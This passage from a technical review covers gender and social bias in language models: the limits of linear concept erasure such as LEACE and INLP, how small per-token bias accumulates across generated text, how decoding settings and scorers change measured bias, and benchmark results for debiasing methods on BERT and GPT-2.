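However, when Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap widened again to 0.158. One likely reason is that the gap compares true-positive rates for women and men within each occupation, while LEACE equalises their average vectors across all occupations together. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this global guarding from guarding within each stratum of the task (here, each occupation), which INLP's refinement aims to achieve.

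Other erasure methods would not have avoided this. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proves that LEACE and several similar projections lead to the same predictions once a developer retrains a linear classifier on the edited vectors, provided that training doesn't penalise large weights. LEACE's small edit is therefore most useful when the rest of the model is left unchanged, which is usually the case with a text generator because retraining one takes a lot of compute.

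### Equal average scores, unequal probabilities

Suppose a developer uses LEACE to remove gender from the last vector in a generator, just before the generator scores the tokens. Each token's score is a linear function of that vector, so the token's average score is now the same for contexts about women and contexts about men. Its average probability can still differ, because the step from scores to probabilities is not linear.

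When a model chooses between two options, a score s gives the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose a word always scores −2 in contexts about men, which gives it a probability of 0.12. In contexts about women, it scores −4 half the time and 0 the other half. The average score is still −2, but the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The model would use the word more than twice as often about women, even though the edit met every condition in the theorem.

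The same thing can happen in a classifier. If these are scores for "invite to interview" and an employer invites everyone who scores above −1, half the women and none of the men get an interview. In a pool with equal numbers of each, guessing that everyone above that cut-off is a woman and everyone else is a man would be right 75% of the time. The theorem allows this because it concerns convex losses, and the error rate is not a convex loss. Logistic regression trained on these scores would learn nothing about gender. The guarantee is therefore a little weaker than its usual summary, that no linear classifier can detect the attribute.

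### Two labels and fifty thousand

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, studied what a classifier's output reveals about gender when it runs on edited vectors. A log-linear model, such as logistic regression, computes linear scores and turns them into probabilities with a softmax. Vectors are log-linearly guarded if no such model can predict gender from them.

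If an edit stops every linear rule from reading gender from the vectors, then the labels from a two-label linear classifier provably don't help anyone guess gender either. Suppose the classifier returns "surgeon" when a linear score is above 0 and "nurse" otherwise. Someone who sees only the label can either guess the same gender every time or guess "man" for one label and "woman" for the other. Each of these strategies is a linear rule applied to the vector. If one of them did better than guessing without the label, a linear rule could read gender from the vectors, and the edit would have failed.

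The proof assumes that the edit also prevents rules with a hard cut-off from predicting the attribute. LEACE does not guarantee this, so the interview example does not contradict the proof. The result is useful in practice for edits that do provide this stronger protection. In data with equal numbers of women and men, if the best linear classifier predicts gender one percentage point better than guessing, the shares of women and men who receive a label differ by at most two points.

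The argument fails with more labels. Imagine vectors of two numbers that form four equal clusters, one in each quarter of a graph. The women are at the upper right and lower left, and the men at the upper left and lower right. Both groups average (0, 0), so logistic regression finds no trace of gender. Now take a softmax classifier with four labels and these weights:

θ₁ = α(1, 1), θ₂ = α(−1, 1), θ₃ = α(−1, −1), θ₄ = α(1, −1)

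A person at (1, 1) gets scores of 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, the first label has a probability of 99.5%. The label identifies the quarter, which identifies the gender, so a classifier with four labels reveals all of the information. A classifier with only two labels could still reveal some of it by cutting off a single corner, because logistic regression's failure to recover gender is the weaker kind of protection.

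Ravfogel and colleagues then tested whether this can happen with real vectors. They removed gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies with a method related to INLP and trained softmax classifiers on the result. With four to eight labels, they found classifiers whose labels revealed gender perfectly. However, they had trained these classifiers to reveal gender, and the labels no longer stood for occupations. The experiment shows that a many-label output can recover gender from guarded vectors, but not how often an ordinary one does.

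A text generator chooses among many labels, one for each token in its vocabulary. Earlier papers had argued that the layer that scores the tokens could not recover an erased attribute because it is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the scores then pass through a softmax, which is not linear. More labels allow more ways to divide up the vectors, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens leaves more room for leakage than 28 occupations do. But the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the occupation classifier either, so the two tasks differ here only in degree.

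### Later layers and later tokens

A developer can also edit a vector in the middle of the network, where the layers that follow are nonlinear and can combine its numbers in ways that no linear classifier can. In the four-cluster example, multiplying the two numbers gives a positive result for every woman and a negative one for every man. Two experiments on word vectors suggest that real vectors also hold information that nonlinear methods can recover. After INLP, a linear classifier could tell male-biased words from female-biased ones only 49.3% of the time, but a small neural network reached 85.0%. After the single projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, a nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6%.

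Belrose and colleagues addressed the problem of later layers with concept scrubbing, which edits every layer. Because an edit to one layer changes what all the later ones receive, the procedure fits LEACE to the first layer, passes the edited vectors to the second, fits LEACE there, and so on. INLP can't be used this way because removing so many dimensions at every layer reduces the output to gibberish.

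Scrubbing part of speech from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, an autoregressive generator, raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing an equal number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model relied on part-of-speech information. Gender is a much narrower attribute, so removing it should raise the error less, but the paper leaves experiments on narrower attributes to future work.

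Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, tested LEACE on GPT-2 and Llama 2 by calculating how much information about an attribute remained in the models' own next-word probabilities, without using a separate classifier. Across grammatical attributes and opinions in restaurant reviews, LEACE removed 64% of this information on average. It removed a little over three-quarters for singular and plural verbs in English, but 57% for grammatical gender in French, where GPT-2 remained nearly as good at choosing the right form of an adjective. They attribute the French result to a weak model. Grammatical gender is not social gender, but these tests show that an edit with a linear guarantee can leave much of the information about an attribute in a generator's actual output.

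Even an edit that reaches every layer does not remove words the generator has already written. Once the generator has written "Her husband", the edit has to deal with those words again at every later step. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that the guarantee holds for the sample on which a developer fitted the edit and does not automatically extend to new data. A job classifier may keep receiving biographies much like those in the sample, but a generator's input may differ more from it, because that input includes the generator's own earlier output, which the edit has altered.

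### How small differences add up

One can calculate how local bias, in Liang and colleagues' sense, adds up to a difference between whole passages. Let p(x) be the probability that a generator writes the text x after a prompt about a man, and q(x) the probability after the same prompt about a woman. Each is a product over tokens:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is the average of log p(x)/q(x) over texts written after the first prompt. It measures how strongly a text points to the prompt that produced it. The logarithm turns the products into sums, which gives the chain rule:

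KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ E[ KL( p(· | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ) ]

The difference between whole texts is therefore exactly the sum of the expected differences at each token. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A difference of 0.01 nats is small. For example, when only two words are possible, it corresponds to one of them having a probability of 50% after one prompt and 57% after the other.

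If the expected difference is 0.01 nats per token, it adds up to 2 nats over a text of 200 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, someone who knew both sets of probabilities and began with even odds would end up with odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the right prompt, taking the geometric mean. After one token, the odds would be only 1.01 to 1. A classifier that returns one label is in the same position as a generator after one token, because it has no further outputs over which the difference can accumulate.

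The same sum limits what a developer can promise about tone. Suppose a program rates each text as favourable or unfavourable. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of unfavourable texts can differ between the two prompts by at most √(KL/2). This limit is 7 percentage points at 0.01 nats and 100 points at 2 nats, where it rules nothing out. A tight bound on each token can therefore give no useful bound on the whole passage. The actual difference in tone may still be tiny, since the inequality gives only an upper limit.

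The chain rule holds for any generator, but a constant difference of 0.01 per token is an assumption. The difference could shrink as the text goes on, because once a story has established that its hero is a surgeon with two children, the wording of the prompt may hardly matter. The difference could also grow if an early choice makes the two stories diverge.

### Gender that a generator needs

Much of the accumulated difference may be legitimate. If one prompt mentions an aunt and the other an uncle, the model might give "she" a probability of 99% after the first and 1% after the second. This correct difference in one pronoun contributes about 4.5 nats, more than twice as much as the 200 slightly biased tokens together. KL divergence includes both correct pronoun differences and stereotypes, so a developer who reduced it to zero would get a generator that was equally likely to write "she"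 after either prompt. This problem doesn't arise for an occupation classifier, because its labels don't have to match anyone's gender.

Early methods for word vectors preserved factual gender by leaving a list of words such as "mother" and "queen" unchanged and editing the rest. In a generator, the vector for a context mixes factual gender ("the sister" leads to "she") with stereotypical gender ("the nurse" leads to "she"). In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) examined how two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B, process both kinds. For each task, they looked for a small set of connections inside the model that reproduces most of its behaviour, and the sets overlapped heavily. In Llama, the connections that linked stereotyped words to "male" or "female" were enough to reproduce the model's full performance on linking "she" to "female".

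Switching off the neurons most involved in stereotypes sharply reduced the models' ability to predict factual gender. Common bias tests can miss this damage because a model with less confident gender predictions overall also scores as less stereotyped. LEACE is a less crude edit than switching off neurons, but it can't separate stereotypes from factual gender either, because it removes whatever correlates linearly with the labels it is given. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) extends the LEACE theorem from a model's vectors to its weights and aims to remove stereotypes while keeping factual gender.

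### Whether linear removal only hides the bias

All this assumes that linear removal works at least for classifiers, which Gonen and Goldberg (2019) disputed in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They examined two methods that measure a word's gender bias by its position along the line from "she" to "he" and try to reduce that bias. One edits finished word vectors to set that position to zero for gender-neutral words, and the other trains new vectors with the same goal.

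Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two methods of removing gender bias from word vectors, Hard Debiasing and GN-GloVe. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, judged by the original vectors, and sorted the debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words with Hard Debiasing and 85.6% with GN-GloVe. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% and 96.5% accuracy, respectively. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A résumé classifier could learn to prefer men from such groupings even without access to the "she"–"he" direction.

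INLP was partly a reply to this. It learns from data which directions to remove. After ten rounds, a linear classifier could identify the gender bias of words only 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions chosen by hand. *Null It Out* also repeats Gonen and Goldberg's tests. After 35 rounds, the overlap between clusters and gender fell from 100% to 0.31%, on a scale where 0 means no relation. A nonlinear classifier of the kind Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance.

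The reply is incomplete because the small neural network reached its 85.0% accuracy on these same vectors, and occupations kept many of their old neighbours. The correlation between an occupation's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

Researchers who work on erasure also answer that INLP protects against a linear layer, which is all it was meant to do. If only a linear layer follows the edit, that layer mostly cannot use information that only a nonlinear program could find. This is a fair defence of INLP in an occupation classifier, where the measured gaps did narrow, but a weaker one in a generator whose later layers are nonlinear.

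If an attribute such as gender were completely erased from a vector, the vector would be statistically independent of gender, and nothing later layers computed from that vector alone could depend on it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes complete erasure as largely an open problem, and Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can achieve it in general without damaging the vectors.

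Newer methods come closer. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measure how much usefulness the vectors lose as more of the attribute is removed, and report that the loss is smaller with more capable models. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that complete erasure can preserve all other information if that information is independent of the attribute. Biographies don't meet this condition because occupation and gender are correlated, so removing every trace of gender from them would also remove some information about occupation.

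### What theory leaves open

These results show what can go wrong, but not how large the effect is in practice. The softmax classifiers that recovered gender, and the neural network that reached 85%, were trained to predict it. A generator's later layers were trained before the edit and may have relied on the directions that it removed. If so, they would make little use of the information that remains, and linear erasure could work much better than it guarantees. The leftover difference per token could be 0.01 nats or a hundredth of that, which over 200 tokens gives odds of 7 to 1 or 1.02 to 1. Only measurements on real generators can settle this, such as GPT-2's bias scores after INLP, or tests of the version that Liang and colleagues apply at every step of generation.

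## How decoding and scoring change the bias that is measured

Researchers who test a text generator have to decide how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities and how to rate the finished texts. These decisions can change the size of the measured bias, and sometimes its direction, so two teams may get different results from the same generator. They would get the same gap in true-positive rates if they tested the same occupation classifier on the same biographies.

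### One distribution, several decoding procedures

Suppose a generator has written "The manager sat down, and then" and gives "he" a probability of 0.55 and "she" 0.45 as the next word. Training set these probabilities, but the decoding procedure determines how often each word appears.

Greedy search picks the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps the b most probable partial texts at each step and returns the most probable one at the end. If "he" has a probability of 0.55 and "she" has a probability of 0.45, greedy search writes "he". Beam search with b = 2 keeps both and extends each of them. If the most probable next word has a probability of 0.4 after "he" and 0.6 after "she", the two texts have probabilities of 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 and 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, so beam search writes "she". Both procedures are deterministic, so each produces the same pronoun every time the prompt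 is repeated.

Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. The vocabulary contains thousands of unsuitable tokens whose small probabilities add up, so developers usually cut them off. Top-k sampling draws from only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both cases, the program rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Developers can also set a temperature T, which changes each probability before the draw:

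p′(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σᵥ p(v)^(1/T)

A temperature below 1 favours the more probable tokens, and as it approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy search. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, developers typically choose the temperature for each application by trial and error.

| Decoding procedure | Share of texts with "he" |
|---|---|
| Greedy search | 100% |
| Beam search, b = 2, with the continuations above | 0% |
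| Sampling, T = 1 | 55% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 60% |
| Sampling, T = 0.2 | 73% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, T = 1 | 55% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.5, T = 1 | 100% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95, T = 1 | 55% |

Decoding, which happens after training, can thus turn an option that is only slightly more probable than the others into the only one that appears in the model's texts. Even mild settings can remove rare options. If "she" had a probability of 0.04 after a sentence about a carpenter and "he" had 0.96, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 would never produce "she".

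### Amplification in real systems

Translation is well suited to studying this effect because translation systems mostly use beam search and a human translation shows which pronoun is right. Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, compared beam search with sampling on German sentences translated into English. They matched the two systems on BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. Where the human translation had "she", sampling also produced "she" 35% of the time and beam search 4%. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search did better than sampling on male pronouns.

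To match the scores, Roberts and colleagues had to stop training the beam-search system after a third of one pass through the data, so the shorter training may explain some of this difference. But fully trained systems showed the same tendency. Beam search and low temperatures raised the share of whichever pronoun was more frequent. In English, they produced more male pronouns, which are more common in the training data. In translations into German, they produced more uses of "sie", which can mean "she", "they" or "you" and is more common than "er" ("he"). In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) improved the accuracy of gender in three language pairs by changing only the search procedure, which also suggests that decoding is partly responsible.

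The effect can be much smaller in a chat model. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write stories about people in 60 occupations. The main character was a woman in 78.6% of the stories with sampling and 81.7% with greedy search. This average can hide larger changes in individual occupations. Greedy search gives each prompt a single gender, so a job that was 60% female with sampling becomes entirely female and one that was 40% female becomes entirely male, and these changes can cancel out in the average.

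Most of that paper concerns diffusion language models, which fill in blanks in almost any order instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA, an open diffusion model, gave a 66% probability to a manager being a woman, but with its default settings it wrote about a female manager in only 21% of stories. Che and colleagues found two causes. At each step, the program draws a candidate for every blank and keeps the candidates with the highest probabilities, so it often discards the less likely pronoun and draws again. This multiplies the odds of the more probable option by about 2.3, which lowers a 40% chance of the other option to 22%. The program also fills in the easiest blanks first, and those words tend to make a male character more likely before it reaches the pronoun. On prompts where the model had given men and women nearly equal probabilities, the share of men rose from 55% when the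 program wrote one token per step to 80% when it wrote four to save time. Autoregressive generators don't have this choice of order, but the result shows that a decoding procedure can make the bias in a model's texts very different from the bias in its probabilities.

### Low bias scores from repetitive text

In their 2021 survey, Sheng and colleagues compared decoding methods on small versions of GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet. They used beam search (b = 16), greedy search, top-k sampling (k = 40) and nucleus sampling (p = 0.95). Three of their metrics reduce bias to a single number, ideally zero. One of these, individual fairness, compares the sentiment of texts whose prompts differ only in the country, occupation or name mentioned. The table gives this score, followed by the number of different words across all the texts.

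| Procedure | GPT | GPT-2 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.12; 349 words | 0.19; 845 words | 0.08; 217 words |
| Greedy search | 0.15; 440 words | 0.19; 880 words | 0.13; 537 words |
| Top-k sampling | 0.27; 1,235 words | 0.32; 2,117 words | 0.27; 1,685 words |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.33; 2,074 words | 0.36; 3,443 words | 0.30; 2,991 words |

Beam search appeared least biased, but it also produced the least varied text. With XLNet, it completed one prompt as "Raven is known for her work." A generator that wrote this about everyone would score as perfectly unbiased. None of the metrics corrected for diversity, so the results don't show whether beam search made the text fairer or just more generic.

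Randomness alone also raises the score for sampling, because the researchers generated only one text per prompt. Suppose texts about each of two countries are equally likely to have a sentiment of +0.5 or −0.5. The generator has no bias between the countries, but if it produces one text about each, their sentiments will differ by 1 half the time, for an average difference of 0.5. Greedy and beam search have no such random variation, so the low scores for beam search are poor evidence that it reduces bias.

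For regard, which runs from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), Sheng and colleagues compared only the two sampling methods, with 1,000 texts per group. Deterministic search would have produced only ten texts per group, one for each prompt. With GPT-2 and top-k sampling, average regard was −0.19 for Black people and 0.04 for white people, a gap of 0.23. With nucleus sampling, the averages were −0.33 and −0.16, a gap of 0.17. Nucleus sampling was less biased but more negative, since regard fell for both groups and fell further for white people. The difference in cut-off may not be the cause, because the top-k runs also used a temperature of 0.7 and the paper mentions no such change for nucleus sampling.

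### The whole range of settings

When researchers compare decoding procedures at one setting each, the result can depend on the settings they chose. Das and Balke (2022), in *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation*, therefore varied temperature and p from 0.2 to 0.9, k from 10 to 110, and beam width from 2 to 30. They used six models (GPT-2, two versions of GPT-Neo and three of GPT-3), although GPT-3 allowed only nucleus sampling. For each setting, the models wrote 150 continuations of 50 tokens for each of ten prompts about Black people and ten about white people. The prompts concerned either jobs or how others saw the person. The score was the share of continuations that a classifier rated as toxic or a sentiment program rated as negative.

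Text was generally less toxic at higher temperatures. For prompts about how others saw a Black person, temperature and toxicity had a significant negative correlation in 19 of 21 tests. The other two correlations were significant and positive, which Das and Balke attribute to chance. At a temperature of 0.9, raising top-p also reduced toxicity in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. Changing top-k or beam width had no consistent effect. The weaker correlations, mostly for GPT-3, deserve caution because some p-values look wrong. For example, two rows that each cover eight settings have correlations of 0.47 and −0.47, but their p-values are 0.24 and 0.02.

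In the same study, at a temperature of 0.9, GPT-2's text was more toxic with top-k sampling at k = 70 than with nucleus sampling at p = 0.6, but less toxic with top-k sampling at k = 50. A researcher who tried only one value of k could therefore conclude that either method produces more toxic text than the other.

With a beam width above 20, GPT-2 wrote more toxic text than with any sampling setting. This result and the earlier finding that beam search is least biased can both be true, although Das and Balke see a contradiction. The earlier metrics measured differences between groups, while this one measures how toxic the text about one group is. For example, if a higher temperature reduced the toxic share of text about Black people from 60% to 30% and of text about white people from 40% to 10%, the gap would still be 20 points.

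More randomness also made the text worse. Das and Balke had 50 crowdworkers rate texts from two of the models for fluency and relevance to the prompt. Fluency fell faster than relevance as p rose. The best compromise between quality and their two bias scores was a p of 0.6 or 0.7 and a temperature of 0.7. Some of the drop in toxicity at high temperatures may be due to the text being less coherent.

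Newer studies have found no general rule for how decoding settings affect bias. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that no single temperature minimised bias across the four models it tested. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) found that a higher temperature could reduce bias in ordinary models but did little in Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers. In tests on Nepali culture, *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that raising p from 0.3 to 0.85 increased models' average agreement with biased statements from 0.364 to 0.414, but hardly changed the bias in texts they completed. *DIF* (2025), which used multiple-choice questions, found that changing the temperature mostly added noise. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic offered no option for greedy decoding, so outside testers could not always remove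 the randomness.

### Prompts, length and classifiers

Decoding is one of several choices that affect the measured bias. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) varied these choices on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and divided the average score of texts about one group by the average for another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the table, a toxicity ratio above 1 means that texts about women (in the last row, Hispanic and Latino Americans) scored as more toxic on average.

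| What changed | Groups and score | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Women/men, toxicity, GPT-2 | 1.27 with short templates | 1.07 with openings from Wikipedia |
| Length | Women/men, toxicity, GPT-2 | 1.07 with 10 new tokens | 1.43 with 50 new tokens |
| Toxicity classifier | Women/men, toxicity, GPT-3 | 1.83 with Detoxify | 0.85 with Perspective API |
| Sentiment program | Women/men, sentiment, GPT-2 | 1.03 with VADER | 0.94 with DistilBERT |
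| Texts counted | Hispanic and Latino/European Americans, toxicity, GPT-2 | 1.32 for the most toxic of 20 texts | 1.05 for the ten most toxic |

One toxicity classifier rated GPT-3's texts about women as 83% more toxic than those about men, while the other rated them as 15% less toxic. Changing the temperature could also reverse the direction of the measured bias. In ten-token continuations, GPT-2 was more toxic about men at a temperature of 0.6 and about women at 1.0.

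Some of these differences may be noise. Akyürek and colleagues give the ratios without margins of error, and ratios are unstable when the scores are small. Texts about Sikhism were rated 18 times as toxic as texts about Hinduism at ten tokens and 3.8 times as toxic at 40, which could happen if very little of the text about Hinduism was toxic. But the disagreement between the toxicity classifiers is too large to dismiss as noise, and it persisted at all four combinations of length and temperature that the researchers tried with the Wikipedia openings.

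A classifier may also score a text on something other than how it treats the group, such as its topic. Detoxify gave a toxicity score of 0.98 to a sentence in which a bride was raped. The sentence is disturbing, but it doesn't insult brides or women. If a debiasing method made a generator avoid such topics, the generator's toxicity score would fall even if it described women the same way as before.

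### A judge that both selects and scores

Chat models now often replace these classifiers. A developer who can't retrain a model can use a second model to rewrite its output, use a judge model to rate the bias before and after, and keep the rewrites that improve the rating. If the same ratings then serve as the evaluation, the method will appear to reduce bias even if it doesn't.

Suppose a judge rates many pairs of messages 2 for how differently they treat two audiences, and a rewriter changes the wording without affecting that difference. The judge reacts arbitrarily to the new wording, rating half the rewritten pairs 1 and half 3. The program keeps those rated 1 and returns the original text for the rest. The average rating falls from 2 to 1.5, although no pair has become fairer. Rerunning the same judge may not reveal the error, because a judge without randomness gives the same text the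 same rating. A second judge whose errors are unrelated to the first one's would still rate the pairs at about 2.

Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, used separate models to rewrite messages, select rewrites and evaluate the results. Three chat models had written the original messages, which were meant to persuade audiences of a given gender and age about climate policy. In 660 pairs, the messages differed only in the audience's gender. For age, each of 330 sets contained one message for each of four age groups, which gave 1,980 pairwise comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the messages. DeepSeek-V3.1, the selection judge, rated from 0 to 3 how much the messages in each pair differed in assertiveness, certainty, pressure to act and warmth. A program accepted a rewrite only if the average of these ratings fell and the wording stayed close to the original. Gemma-4-31B then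 rated the final pairs without information about the audiences or which messages had changed, and Olmo-3.1-32B repeated the ratings as a check.

The rewriter aimed to bring the two messages closer on the Persuasion Bias Index (PBI), a score that a program computes from word lists:

PBI = agency + certainty + 0.1 × imperatives

The simplest rule always rewrote the message with the lower PBI. Gemma's average rating fell by 0.0098 for the gender pairs, a change too small to distinguish from zero, and by 0.0163 for the age pairs. An adaptive rule, which tried rewriting each message and kept the better result, lowered the ratings by 0.0216 and 0.0259 respectively. More than half of its advantage over the simple rule came from editing more pairs, not from better choices of which message to edit. Of the 660 gender pairs, 61 improved, 24 got worse and the rest stayed the same. The improvements measured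 by the selection judge therefore partly appeared in the ratings of a judge that had no role in selection, but they were tiny on a scale from 0 to 3, and Islam does not claim that a reader would notice them.

A separate test covered methods that targeted the PBI gap without using the selection judge's ratings to choose texts. Each method reduced the gap, but Gemma's average over the four dimensions rose.

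| Method | Gender: PBI gap | Gender: Gemma's rating | Age: PBI gap | Age: Gemma's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 0.727 | 0.708 | 0.744 | 0.818 |
| Rule-based word changes | 0.309 | 0.761 | 0.298 | 0.859 |
| All of Qwen's rewrites | 0.565 | 0.798 | 0.585 | 0.886 |
| Qwen's rewrites that passed checks on PBI and wording | 0.504 | 0.741 | 0.538 | 0.844 |

Olmo's ratings also rose, and all the increases were statistically significant. One possible explanation is that the PBI is a sum. Suppose one message scores 2 for agency and 0 for certainty, and the other scores 0 and 1. The totals are 2 and 1. Raising the second message's certainty to 2 closes the gap in the totals but widens the gap in certainty from 1 to 2. The PBI also leaves out warmth, which was higher in messages for women and rose with the age of the audience.

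An independent judge solves the circularity problem, but its ratings may still be wrong. Gemma and Olmo gave identical ratings in only 25% to 69% of cases, depending on the dimension, and Olmo's certainty ratings averaged 0.78 points higher than Gemma's. The effects of rewriting were 0.01 to 0.03 points, so they are meaningful only as differences between ratings from the same judge. One human annotator rated 160 pairs, and those ratings correlated only weakly with Gemma's and DeepSeek's (0.21 to 0.35). Automatic checks also flagged more than half of the edited messages for possible changes in meaning. Islam does not treat these flags as proven errors, but one accepted rewrite changed the age group the message addressed.

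### What a result on generated text has to state

Readers can interpret a bias score for generated text only if the report includes the prompts, the decoding settings (the procedure, its temperature, k, p or beam width, and the length of the texts), the number of texts, the scorer and a measure of quality. All of these must stay the same when comparing scores before and after debiasing. Akyürek and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement with several prompt sets, settings and scorers and showing all the results in one table, with human ratings for a sample. Che and colleagues recommend that tests of diffusion models report bias in the model's probabilities separately from bias added by the decoding procedure. This separation would also help with autoregressive generators.

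The number of texts determines how small a difference a test can detect. If about 30% of the texts about each of two groups are negative, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 13 percentage points with 100 texts per group and 4 points with 1,000. The true margin is larger when many texts come from the same few prompts, because those texts resemble each other. Researchers also need to state which texts they counted, because the worst of 20 texts and the average of all 20 can lead to different conclusions.

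A report has to name the scorer and disclose whether the scorer also helped to choose the texts. The measure of quality should cover diversity as well as fluency, or a method could succeed by making every text short and bland. Each group's average score is as important as the gap between groups, because the gap can narrow when the texts about one group get worse.

Stereotype scores, which involve no generated text, avoid most of these problems but miss any bias that decoding adds.

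## The same debiasing methods compared across model types

Stereotype scores are useful here because the same test items work on models that write text and on models that only fill gaps. Meade and colleagues used them for the first large-scale comparison of debiasing methods for pretrained language models. They applied five methods to three models that fill gaps (BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa) and one autoregressive generator (GPT-2), targeting gender, race and religion in turn. The models were small even for the time. BERT had about 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and GPT-2 about 124 million.

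### The five methods

For counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), Meade and colleagues swapped dozens of pairs of gendered words, such as "uncle" and "aunt", in a tenth of English Wikipedia. To reduce religious bias, they swapped words within groups of three, such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque". They then trained each model on the original and altered sentences for another 2,000 steps.

Dropout, a standard training technique, sets some of a network's internal values to zero at random so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Earlier work on BERT and ALBERT found that raising the dropout rate during extra training reduced gender bias, perhaps because zeroing more values keeps a model from learning unwanted associations between words. Meade and colleagues again used a tenth of Wikipedia for the extra training, but didn't swap any words.

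SentenceDebias edits a model's vectors. A program collects sentences that contain gendered words, makes a copy of each with the gender swapped, encodes both versions and subtracts one vector from the other. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the directions v₁ … v_K along which these differences vary most. To debias a new vector h, the program removes the part that lies along them:

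h′ = h − Σₖ (h · vₖ) vₖ

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) also subtracts directions, but finds them by repeatedly training classifiers to predict gender. Both methods come from work on vectors for classifiers, so running them on GPT-2 tests whether they also work on text generators.

The fifth method, Self-Debias, comes from text generation. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, start from the idea that a model which has learned to produce discriminatory text can also recognise it. At each step, the program computes the next-word probabilities twice. The first time, the model receives the text so far, x. The second time, it receives the same text after a prefix that invites bias, such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:". A word that becomes more probable after the prefix is suspect, and the program reduces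 its probability:

Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | prefix, x)

p̃(w | x) ∝ α(Δ(w)) · p(w | x)

α(Δ) = 1 if Δ ≥ 0, and e^(λΔ) if Δ < 0

The constant λ sets the strength of the correction, and in practice α never falls below 0.01. Suppose the text is "The woman worked as a", and "nurse" has a probability of 0.20 without the prefix and 0.26 with it. Then Δ is −0.06. With λ = 50, α is e⁻³, or about 0.05, which reduces 0.20 to 0.01. If the prefix made no other word more probable, the other words keep their total of 0.80, and "nurse" has a probability of about 1.2% after rescaling. With λ = 10, its probability would be about 12%.

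The penalty depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio. If the prefix raised an insult's probability tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, Δ would be only −0.009. Even with λ = 50, the insult would keep about 64% of its original probability. The method therefore acts mainly on words that were already fairly likely.

Schick and colleagues give three reasons for using the indirect method rather than asking the model for unbiased text. Models of that period handled negation badly. The indirect method also makes it easy to correct for several kinds of bias at once. Most importantly, it interferes less with the text. People rarely say that a text is "not racist" unless someone might think it was, so a direct request could itself change what the model writes about.

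### Gender results for BERT and GPT-2

The table gives three results for each model after gender debiasing. The first is the stereotype score on StereoSet, where 50 is the target. The second is perplexity on Wikipedia text. For BERT, this is a pseudo-perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts each word from the words on both sides. This is easier than predicting it from only the words before it, so only changes within the same model are meaningful. The third is the average score on GLUE after further training on each of its nine language understanding tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

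| Method | Stereotype score: BERT | Stereotype score: GPT-2 | Perplexity: BERT | Perplexity: GPT-2 | GLUE: BERT | GLUE: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.28 | 62.65 | 4.47 | 30.16 | 77.74 | 73.01 |
| CDA | 59.61 | 64.02 | 4.10 | 35.34 | 77.52 | 74.21 |
| Dropout | 60.66 | 63.35 | 4.20 | 37.37 | 76.28 | 73.16 |
| INLP | 57.25 | 60.17 | 6.15 | 42.53 | 76.76 | 73.06 |
| SentenceDebias | 59.37 | 56.05 | 4.48 | 65.49 | 77.81 | 72.63 |
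| Self-Debias | 59.34 | 60.84 | 5.49 | 31.91 | – | – |

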